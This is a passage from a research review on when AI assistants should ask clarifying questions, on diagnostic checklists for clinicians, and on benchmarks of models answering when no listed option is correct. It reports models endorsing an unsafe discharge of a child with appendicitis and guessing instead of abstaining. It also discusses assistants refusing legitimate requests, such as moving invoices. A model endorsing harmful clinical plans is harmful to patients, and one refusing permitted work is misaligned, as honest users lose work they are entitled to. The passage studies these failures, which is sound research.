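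In the main experiment, a language model played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, and in the other the user could correct a wrong one. The table shows the most accurate setting of each method when a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the assistant:

| Method | Questions (no corrections allowed) | Score | Questions plus corrections (corrections allowed) | Score |
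|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| REIGN | 5.3 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.57 |

The scores differ little, but the range is narrow, since even a model that paraphrased the right answers scored only 0.62. REVOIR's clearest advantage is that it bothered users less when they could correct it. It treated corrections as further evidence of what the user wants, so it often answered first and waited for a reaction. With the stronger model GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, the entropy-based methods scored close to REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

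None of these experiments involved real users. Nine people from the researchers' university reviewed some of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was satisfactory. They preferred one answer over the other in 57 comparisons, and the scoring model had ranked the same answer higher in 41 of them.

A second test used a simulated household in which the assistant prepared breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. An assistant that never asked questions satisfied 28% of the preferences, and one that always asked satisfied about 51% with 22 questions. REVOIR reached about the same level with two questions, and between 56% and 59% when it also had profiles of other users. A few well-chosen questions gave most of the benefit of asking, though the researchers didn't test the entropy-based methods on this task.

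### When all five readings are wrong

REVOIR has no direct way of detecting that all its readings miss the user's intent. Low scores in the second step are a hint, because they mean that the readings conflict with the conversation. But normalisation removes this hint, as in the invoice example, where scores of 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 produce the same weights as scores of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Developers could keep the original scores and treat five low ones as a warning, without extra computation.

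The imagined replies don't help either, because every imagined user holds one of the five readings the model proposed. If those readings are five different reasons for deleting the March invoices, none of the replies would change what the assistant does. The assistant therefore finds no value in asking a question and deletes the files.

REVOIR can recover from missing an interpretation if it asks a question for some other reason. If the user replies that the auditors need the files in their own folder, the model can add that interpretation to its list. A correction after the assistant has acted would do the same. That is soon enough for a question about a film, but it may be too late if the assistant has deleted a file.

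The main experiments don't report separately on cases where the true intent was missing from the list, so they don't show how often REVOIR recovers from that. The researchers also tested unexpected responses by having the simulated user answer one in five questions unhelpfully, for example with "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still matched or beat the other methods, but this doesn't show that it can recover from a missing intent, because such a user may want something already on the list.

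A sixth entry for "something else" could give the system a reason to ask. Suppose this entry has a weight of 17% and an error wastes 60 minutes. Acting on any of the five readings then wastes at least 10.2 minutes on average, so a two-minute open question is worthwhile even if deletion is the right action under all five readings.

### Asking, testing and refusing too much

The harms of testing also explain why more caution isn't always better. In the medical example above, a patient with a 1% probability of disease is below the testing threshold. A positive result would raise the probability only to about 8%, well below the 20% needed for treatment. The result wouldn't change the treatment, but it may worry the patient and lead to further tests.

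Doing nothing can also harm the user, as Horvitz recognised when designing LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Suppose an unwanted action does 10 points of harm, a missed opportunity 5 and a question 1. The program should then do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 90%, and act above 90%. If the user is busy and a question does 4 points of harm, asking is never the best choice, so the program should act above 67% and otherwise do nothing.

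How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else they have to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that share one human supervisor in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* They distinguish the interruption itself, the time the supervisor spends answering and the delay while an agent waits. A question from one agent can hold up a more urgent question from another, so an agent may do better to search existing records first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, but the chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so at some point the agent should ask.

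An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can carry on while the supervisor answers. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took the other agents into account reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. But Wang and colleagues assume that each agent can identify the information it lacks. The invoice assistant has overlooked the auditors' folder, so it wouldn't ask about it.

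In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score models on their final answers, and also on whether they ask ineffective questions or keep asking once the user's meaning is clear. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they asked questions. Needless questions might also make errors more harmful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) proposes that users who have answered a question may feel that the assistant understands them, which could affect how far they rely on its answer. Asking too many questions is probably not the main problem with current models, though. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

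When a request is legitimate, refusing it burdens the user more than any other form of caution. If the assistant refuses to move the invoices because the user might be hiding them, an honest user has to move the files by hand shortly before an audit. Asking where the files should go would usually be less of a burden. It would not reliably expose someone who is hiding records, because that person can lie, and the simple asking rule works only if the answer is truthful. To guard against concealment, the assistant could avoid destroying the only copy of any file.

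## Do prompts to reconsider help clinicians?

An extra check is worth the time if it corrects wrong answers often enough. Several trials have measured how often it does so for clinicians. They also test a disagreement between two camps: Croskerry's expects a general question such as "What else could it be?" to help, while Norman's expects more from a list of specific diseases.

### A prompt, a complete list and an incomplete list

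*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared these aids directly. In Berlin, 90 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, all played by the same actor in 30-second videos. The students chose freely from 30 tests, such as a pulse reading, a chest X-ray or a recording of the heart, and interpreted the results themselves. They then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

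The researchers randomly assigned 30 students to work without any aid. Another 31 received a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before choosing. The other 29 received the same prompt and a list of 17 diagnoses for breathlessness. The list included the right diagnosis for only three of each student's six cases, and the researchers warned these students that the answer might be missing.

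| Aid | Accuracy | Right diagnosis among the student's own candidates | Mean confidence | Time per case (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | – | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 0.53 | 69% | 65 | 3:28 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 0.75 | 89% | 73 | 3:52 |
| List without it | 0.43 | 66% | 68 | 4:20 |

Only the list with the right diagnosis significantly improved accuracy compared with no aid. After adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, the researchers estimated its benefit at 23 percentage points and the prompt's at 4. The 95% confidence interval for the prompt (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) ran from 5 points worse to 14 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. For the incomplete list, the interval ran from 15 points worse to 9 points better, so the trial doesn't establish that such a list does harm. Kämmer and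 colleagues still think it might, and they cite earlier research in which a computer's wrong reading of an electrocardiogram could make doctors less accurate.

The diagnoses that students wrote down help explain these results. Students given only the prompt wrote down 3.7 diagnoses per case, about as many as people in earlier studies considered without a prompt. Assuming that every student who answered correctly had also written the answer down, these students never listed the right diagnosis in 31% of cases, and in another 16% they listed it but chose something else. With the complete list, these figures were 11% and 14%. The list helped mainly by supplying a diagnosis that students would otherwise have missed.

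This result partly supports both camps. Students who picked the right disease from the list must have known something about it, so they needed a reminder, as Ely and his co-authors would expect. But the reminder had to name the disease, since an instruction to consider alternatives did not noticeably help students think of it.

### More confidence without more accuracy

Both lists significantly raised students' confidence, by about 10 points after adjustment, but only the complete list raised their accuracy. As a rough comparison, if the confidence ratings are read as percentages, confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points with no aid and by 25 points with the incomplete list, despite the warning. The researchers didn't test a group without the warning, so nobody knows whether it kept confidence from rising further.

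For safety, whether doctors are less confident when they are wrong matters more than how confident they are overall. Kämmer and colleagues measured this by subtracting each student's mean confidence in wrong answers from their mean confidence in right ones. The difference averaged 11 points with no aid, 17 with the prompt, 10 with the incomplete list and 3 with the complete list. The prompt may have helped students recognise their mistakes, but the groups did not differ significantly, and six cases per student are too few for a precise measure.

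A safeguard can also seem useful to doctors without making them more accurate. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested SLOW, a set of four questions about whether the doctor is sure, what data are lacking, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case could be. Seventy-six doctors and medical students completed an online trial with ten cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. Those who had to go through the questions for each case solved 2.8 cases on average, which was not significantly different from the 3.1 solved by those without them.

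In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students talked through the cases aloud, most of them using the tool. They felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. They rarely changed an answer, but many who had made a mistake took extra precautions after considering the opposite, which made their plans safer. This benefit doesn't show up in a count of correct diagnoses, but it would matter in practice because a patient with the wrong diagnosis and a good follow-up plan may still get the right treatment in time.

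The online trial was weaker than intended because about three-quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving fewer than half the planned number of participants. Those using the tool, called SLOW, spent about 25 minutes on the cases, compared with 23 for the others, which was not a significant difference. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some participants clicked through the prompts without considering them.

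### Why checklists work better in surgery

*Evidence on Use of Clinical Reasoning Checklists for Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2020), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), offers an explanation for such disappointing results. Successful hospital checklists list very specific tasks. One that reduces infections from intravenous lines begins with washing hands with soap, and the surgical checklist begins with confirming the patient's identity. These checklists prevent slips (failures of attention) and lapses (failures of memory). In both, the clinician has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, like the bomber pilot who forgot the elevator locks.

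A wrong diagnosis is more often a faulty plan than a plan carried out badly. A doctor who has mistaken a blood clot for asthma may carry out every step of asthma treatment perfectly. Prompting the doctor with "What else can it be?" then means having them evaluate work they have just finished, AHRQ writes, "without any suggestion of what they might have missed".

On this account, a diagnostic checklist should work best when its items resemble those in surgery. A checklist for reading ECGs includes steps such as calculating the heart rate, and cardiology fellows in one experiment made an average of 0.39 errors with it and 1.04 without it. A checklist for chest X-rays raised the share of abnormalities that medical students detected from 42% to 50%. But AHRQ reports that when researchers later compared the ECG checklist with a debiasing checklist and with no checklist, they found no significant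 overall differences.

In another experiment, residents used a checklist for examining the heart. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but only if they could gather more information while using the checklist, rather than just review the same evidence.

AHRQ also describes a trial that compared a content checklist with Ely's general one. In Japan, 188 medical students read five cases and gave their three most likely diagnoses for each, first unaided and then again after reading each checklist. They earned three points for ranking the correct diagnosis first, two for second and one for third, for a maximum of 15 across the five cases. One group read the content checklist first, and its average rose from 7.21 unaided to 7.96 after that checklist. The other group read the general checklist first and did not improve significantly. Its average rose from 8.25 unaided to 8.77 after it had also read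 the content checklist. No group answered again without a checklist, so part of the gain could come from reconsidering the cases, though students who reconsidered them with the general checklist improved little.

The gains came from the three harder cases, one of which was an aortic dissection. On the two easier cases, students did worse after reading the content checklist, presumably because some of them saw other diseases on it and abandoned a correct first answer. Kämmer and colleagues, by contrast, found that a complete list helped with easy cases too.

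If checklists sometimes lead doctors to abandon correct diagnoses, their value depends on what share of a doctor's cases are hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a checklist corrects the diagnosis in 10 of every 100 hard cases but introduces an error in 3 of every 100 easy ones. It then improves overall accuracy only if more than 23% of cases are hard. Experiments often use a larger share of complex cases than most clinicians see, which is one reason AHRQ suspects that these studies overestimate the benefit. Doctors often can't tell in advance which cases are hard, so they can't simply save the checklist for those.

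### Teaching students to catch their own biases

Croskerry proposed that training early in a career could make doctors less prone to bias. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested this with 191 final-year medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation. In the first week, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar modelled on Croskerry's teaching. They learned about availability bias and search satisficing, in which a doctor finds one diagnosis and misses a second, and practised strategies against both on sample cases. The other 46 were given that time for private study.

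At the end of the rotation, the students diagnosed six cases based on X-rays and ECGs. Two had a second diagnosis to find, such as an irregular heart rhythm in a patient with a heart attack. Of the trained students, 52% looked for it, compared with 48% of the others. Among those who looked, 54% of the trained students and 48% of the others found it. Two cases had an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one, and 45% of each group got it right. None of these differences was significant.

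The other two cases had only one diagnosis each, to test whether training made students search too much. It didn't, as 64% of the trained students named a second diagnosis that wasn't there, compared with 77% of the others. But both figures are at least as high as the share who looked for a second diagnosis when there was one. The students had trouble telling when there was more to find, rather than simply stopping too early, and a reminder to keep searching doesn't teach them how to tell.

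The trial was limited because the researchers assigned the first eight groups of students to the seminar and the next three to private study, rather than randomising them. It also had only enough students to reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

### How large the average effect is

Prakash and two co-authors reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals and could calculate a combined effect size only for guided reflection, in which clinicians deliberately re-examine a diagnosis they have made. The effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.52. If scores follow a bell curve, an average clinician who reflects would outscore about 65% of those who don't. The reviewers also considered immediate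 feedback promising, but the studies of it had too many methodological problems to combine.

A later meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), includes 29 studies with 2,732 participants. Three of the studies trained participants with a tool before measuring its effect, and their results accounted for much of the variation between studies. Without those three, the effect size was 0.20, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.29, which means the average clinician with a tool would outscore about 58% of those without one.

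If scores typically vary by 20 percentage points around the average, an effect size of 0.20 amounts to 4 points, the same as Kämmer's estimate for the prompt. Neither Kämmer's trial nor Sherbino's was large enough to reliably detect a benefit of that size, so their failure to detect one doesn't show that prompts do nothing.

The meta-analyses don't settle which kind of safeguard works best, though. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016) concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while strategies that reorganise their knowledge bring small but consistent benefits. The 2022 meta-analysis found no significant differences between subgroups of studies, so it doesn't clearly support that contrast. Guided reflection is also hard to classify as either kind of strategy. It slows doctors down, but it also makes them compare specific diseases with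 specific findings, which may help them recall and organise what they know. Nor does it always work: Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) found no effect on medical students' accuracy.

Reviewers disagree about whether the small average benefit justifies using these tools in practice. The 2022 meta-analysis calls the benefit clinically important and suggests that hospitals could use such tools routinely. In 2020, AHRQ had judged that diagnostic checklists were not ready for clinical practice, because researchers had mostly tested them in experiments and had hardly studied how much time they take or how many unnecessary tests they lead to. The average benefit of 0.20 also comes from experiments, so it doesn't resolve these concerns.

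### Trials with real patients

Very few trials have tested these safeguards in ordinary care. The 2025 review *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that researchers have studied how clinicians think mainly in experiments and simulations. AHRQ's table of checklist studies includes only one clinical trial, *Checklists to prevent diagnostic errors* (Ely and Graber, 2015). It randomised 14 primary care physicians who saw 100 patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. After the history and examination, one group read aloud a content checklist for the patient's main complaint. They did not make significantly fewer errors than those giving usual care, but a trial of this size could have detected only a very large effect.

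Software can produce a list of possible diagnoses tailored to the patient. Wolf Hautz, who also worked on Kämmer's trial, led a much more ambitious test in emergency departments, which alternated between periods with and without such software. In *Diagnoses Supported by a Computerised Diagnostic Decision Support System Versus Conventional Diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and Hautz (2025) conclude that researchers should now identify the contexts in which these programs are effective, which suggests that the program did not improve diagnosis in every context.

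Doctors have also tried diagnostic time-outs in outpatient care. According to PSNet, a doctor received an alert to reconsider the diagnosis when a patient returned within two weeks of an urgent care visit. *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* reports that doctors responded to 82 of 135 alerts and took new action after 13% of them. Six months later, the diagnosis had changed in 13% of cases. The doctors found the pauses brief and fairly easy to fit into their work. But these figures don't show whether the alerts prevented errors, because new actions can include useless tests and some diagnoses would have changed anyway.

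The best results in real care come from alerts about something specific. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 26 studies in clinical settings, nine of them randomised. In one randomised trial, a program searched medical records for findings that might indicate cancer but that nobody seemed to have followed up. Alerting clinicians to these findings shortened the time to a diagnostic evaluation. This fits AHRQ's account, because forgetting to follow up a suspicious scan is usually a lapse. The clinician only has to act on a result already in the record, not think of a new disease.

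### The defenders' reply

Supporters of debiasing can argue that these trials tested weak versions of it. Sherbino's students had a single seminar and took the test more than three weeks later. Sherbino and colleagues acknowledge that repeated teaching might work better. They also suggest that experienced doctors could gain more than novices, because they rely more on fast thinking, while novices already reason slowly and deliberately. Kämmer and colleagues think their prompt may have been too vague and might need to specify how many alternatives to find, when to look for them and how to test them. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, describes the research on bias training as mixed overall but tending to show a benefit.

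Short training is a weaker explanation for the poor results than it seems. In an earlier pilot, Sherbino, Yip and colleagues tested 47 of 56 students immediately after similar training and found that they still applied it poorly, so forgetting can't be the main problem. Mamede's two-hour exercise in Brazil still helped residents a week later, so a brief session can evidently work when it teaches doctors how to tell particular diseases apart.

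The objection about timing is more persuasive. Most of the trials required a check on every case, whether or not anything was wrong with the first diagnosis. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a 2026 review, calls awareness of the diseases a weak safeguard on its own, because biases operate when the clinician thinks the diagnosis is settled. Like Ely and colleagues, it recommends a time-out when a treatment doesn't work as expected, such as when asthma medicine fails to help. The outpatient alerts came closest to testing this, but a return visit is a cruder sign of a wrong diagnosis than a failed treatment.

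A trial that could settle whether these prompts help would take place in ordinary care with experienced doctors. It would start a check only after an event specified in advance, such as a failed treatment. Clinics would alternate at random between usual care, a pause without instructions, a pause with general questions and a pause with a content checklist. The pause without instructions would show how much of any benefit comes from extra time alone. Doctors would practise beforehand and receive feedback, so that training limited to a single seminar could not explain a poor result.

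Before and after each pause, the doctors would record their candidate diagnoses and their confidence. Months later, reviewers who didn't know which aid each doctor had used would determine the right diagnosis. They would also count the extra tests and the correct diagnoses that doctors had abandoned. If general questions led doctors to add or return to the right diagnosis more often than the plain pause did, the results would support Croskerry's camp. If only the content checklist did so, and only when it named the disease, they would support Norman's.

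Such a trial would have to be much larger than Ely and Graber's, which had 100 patients. Sherbino and colleagues cite estimates that 7% to 17% of primary care cases involve a diagnostic error. If a safeguard reduced the error rate from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

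## Do language models answer when no listed answer is right?

Researchers can test a language model for premature closure more directly than they can test a doctor, by deleting the right answer from an exam question and seeing whether the model still picks one of the others. In the Berlin trial, students whose list lacked the right diagnosis could write in another one, but a model in this kind of test can only abstain or choose a wrong answer.

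### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on 500 questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the right answer from half of the questions and shuffled these with the intact ones. The instructions allowed abstaining if no option was appropriate, but the models still chose an answer for 55% to 81% of the MedQA questions with no right answer listed, depending on the model, and for 53% to 82% of the AfriMed-QA ones.

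The researchers then added a safety prompt that told the models to abstain unless "highly confident that one of the options is clearly correct". On both sets, the average rate of answering unanswerable questions fell from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost an average of only 1 percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. The fifth, Grok 3, improved most on the unanswerable questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones.

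For the other four models, the safety prompt prevented about 18 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions and led to one fewer right answer per 100 answerable ones. If a wrong answer prevented and a right answer lost count equally, the prompt helps overall when more than about 5% of questions have no right answer listed.

The 70% figure probably overstates the problem, because removing the best answer can leave other acceptable ones. Medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and the second-best option may be a reasonable choice. A model may also choose a wrong option because it lacks the knowledge to answer the question.

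*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) reduced both problems by using mathematics questions, whose answers are easier to verify. It counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly in every run when the right answer was listed. When the right answer was removed, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time. These models could evidently solve the problems, so ignorance does not explain why they chose a wrong option. The rate also depends on the subject. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 13% of the mathematics questions it could solve, but for 42% in a smaller set covering many subjects.

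### Three failures under one name

Handler and colleagues define premature closure in a model as committing to a response when the available information does not support a safe one. Their definition covers choosing from a list with no valid option, answering with too little information, and carrying out an unsafe instruction. To measure the last two, they used 861 health conversations from a test called HealthBench and 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model failed, before and after the researchers added a safety prompt:

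| Model | MedQA, right answer removed | HealthBench conversations | Requests written to provoke unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The table gives little reason to treat these three failures as one. If a single underlying tendency caused them, the models should rank similarly on each test. But without the safety prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on MedQA and best on the provocative requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on MedQA and second worst on HealthBench. Five models are too few to be sure, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers to the two open-ended tests, including its own.

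In HealthBench conversations with missing context, the models failed in 73% to 96% of cases when nothing suggested danger and in 5% to 36% when the situation might be urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond better to explicit signs of risk than to missing information.

However, a model failed a low-risk conversation if it answered without asking for clarification, and an urgent one if it gave advice without appropriately directing the person to care. A model that never asked a question but sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would fail the low-risk conversations and pass many of the urgent ones. The figures therefore show that models seldom ask for missing details, but not that signs of danger lead them to detect what is missing.

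One low-risk conversation also shows how much this use of "premature closure" differs from the medical one. A patient described recurrent hand tremors and gave little context. Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis, some interim advice and a recommendation to seek follow-up care. A doctor who lists several possible causes has not settled on any of them. Grok 3's answer was at fault because it didn't first ask for more information about the patient.

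Outside medicine, models also tend to answer vague questions without mentioning that information is missing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports on 471 answers to questions that left out what they referred to. Only 27 of the answers, or 5.7%, stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context before answering, and 52% were wrong.

Carrying out an unsafe instruction is another kind of failure. One request described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. In those cases, asking "What else could it be?" would not have helped, because the model already had the right diagnosis. It needed to refuse the instruction, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

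The safety prompt for these open-ended tests instructed models to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies and to express uncertainty when information was lacking. It lowered the failure rate by 4 to 8 percentage points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 on the provocative requests, but every model still failed on more than half of the provocative requests. The prompt did not make models more hesitant when they had enough information. They asked for clarification or escalated in 3.5% of those conversations with or without it.

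### Finding the right answer and rejecting wrong ones

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared how often 17 models find a right answer with how often they reject a list of wrong ones. The material included two sets of exam questions and a set of real cases from *JAMA* and its sister journals, in which the model chooses what the doctor should do next. In one version of each question, the model chose between the right answer and up to four wrong ones. In another, the researchers replaced the right answer with "None of the above" and told the model to choose it after ruling out the rest.

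On the *JAMA* cases with three wrong options, the average model found the right answer 52.5% of the time but chose "None of the above" only 26.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random choice. Guo and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the "humility deficit" and report that it generally grows with model size. The table gives the rates for the smallest and largest model in each family they tested, and for two OpenAI models of undisclosed size. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

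| Model | Finds the right answer | Rejects three wrong ones | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 38.7% | 12.9% | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3% | 21.0% | 40.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
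| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

The difference grows with model size in three of the families, but it hardly changes in Qwen 3, and it is smaller for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-4o. A small difference can also be misleading. The smallest Llama model has almost none because it did no better than chance at either task.

In every family, the largest model rejected wrong answers more often than the smallest. The gap between accuracy and the rate of rejecting wrong answers still grew, because accuracy improved faster. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy and the lowest abstention rate, but by their figures it rejected wrong answers more often than any other model on these cases. Larger models were therefore no less cautious than smaller ones on this test, though even the best model accepted a wrong answer half the time.

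Adding wrong options made the lists harder to reject. GPT-5.2 rejected a single wrong answer 84% of the time, two 63% and three 51%. If the model had an independent 16% chance of accepting each option, it would reject two 70% of the time and three 59%. Chance alone would therefore make a longer list harder to reject, as with the robot's many possible objectives.

The wording of the option also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 abstained on about 50% of the *JAMA* cases when the option was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". These phrases don't mean quite the same thing, and a model that has ruled out every treatment might reasonably avoid "I don't know" because it knows they are all wrong. But each question offered only one such phrase, and choosing it was always better than choosing a wrong treatment. GPT-5.2 therefore chose a wrong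 treatment in many cases where it could reject the whole list if the option was worded differently.

Models also rarely chose "I don't know" when it appeared alongside "None of the above". They chose it for an average of 5% of the *JAMA* cases and chose a wrong answer for 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases in every set.

CLEAR can't show whether a model abstains too readily, because it never offers an abstention option together with the right answer. A model that always chose "None of the above" would get a perfect score for rejecting wrong answers. To measure whether a model abstains only when it should, a test has to offer that option both when the right answer is listed and when it isn't.

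### Asking for too little information

Unlike CLEAR, which supplied the evidence with each question, the OncoRounds benchmark made models request it (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*). The study tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer and related disorders. Each case had three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital investigation and a final stage with detailed genetic results. In each round, the model could request one item at a time, such as a blood count or a biopsy, before giving a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

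The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the average was 56%. All 32 models scored lowest on listing alternatives, averaging 44%, compared with 67% for the diagnosis itself.

The models obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Several requested one or two items and then answered without reading genetic results that could have changed the treatment. Models that obtained more of the data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that requesting more data would raise a particular model's score, because stronger models may be better at both gathering and interpreting evidence.

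Braitsch and colleagues also report that early errors tended to persist. A model's first-round diagnosis was not fully correct in 323 cases, and in 66% of these, the last-round diagnosis was not fully correct either. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, but 216 of the 323 first-round diagnoses were already partly correct, and the last round required more precise diagnoses.

In one case, models correctly diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and later correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia. They made the change in response to new evidence, so they were hardly anchored to the first diagnosis. They still received only partial credit because they left out details of the leukaemia's subtype and risk category.

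The last diagnosis was fully correct in only 49% of cases where the first was fully correct, and in 34% of cases where the first was wrong or incomplete. Some of that gap of about 15 points probably reflects harder cases and weaker models rather than the effect of a poor start. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 107 of 630 in the first round to 73 in the last.

Models also varied widely in how often they corrected their early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six, whereas Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

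Braitsch and colleagues compare the models to novice doctors, who they say make the same errors of search satisficing, anchoring and premature closure. No novice doctors took the test, so the comparison rests on earlier descriptions of how novices think. The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.6 to label errors in 1,008 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer, from 17 of the models. The three errors attributed to novices were the most common, but Claude marked an error of any kind in only 8.8% of the traces.

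The 8.8% may be too low, because the researchers did not count incomplete investigations, missed findings or wrong diagnoses as reasoning errors, which other parts of the test measured. A trace can also read well but rest on too little data. On the other hand, labels from a single model are weak evidence of bias, given how little physicians agreed when Zwaan and colleagues asked them to identify biases. OncoRounds shows that models requested too little information in the last round, but not that they did so for the same reasons as novices.

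### Results from newer models

Newer versions have since replaced the leading models in all three medical studies. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested more recent ones, though on Arctic science rather than medicine. They wrote 194 questions about findings in research papers and offered four answers plus "I abstain from answering". In one version of each question, one of the four answers was right. In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced it. The table shows how often each model abstained:

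| Model | Right answer listed | Right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Astra abstained on 74% of the questions without a right answer, but also on 63% of the questions that had one. The first figure alone would make it look cautious in a test like CLEAR. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

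With the right answer listed, Astra chose correctly about 34% of the time and wrongly about 3%. Once the right answer was removed, it would ideally have abstained on all of these questions, but its wrong choices rose to 26%. About two-thirds of its lost right answers therefore became wrong ones, and only a third became abstentions. Some of the dataset's questions may be faulty, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

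A model may reject wrong answers more reliably when it can check them against a text. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage, five questions and a shared list of possible answers with two of the right ones removed. The instructions allowed "none" as an answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a listed answer for only 17% of the questions whose right answer was missing, compared with 90% in the Arctic test, but it also wrongly declined to answer 20% of the questions whose right answer was listed. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the lower rate to the passage alone, and several smaller open models answered almost every unanswerable question even with the passage.

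When Eltahir and colleagues gave each question its own list of options that included "none of these", all 11 models answered fewer unanswerable questions, but ten also declined more answerable ones. Newer models have therefore not solved the problem, and how large it appears still depends on how a test presents the option to abstain.

### Do exam scores teach models to guess?

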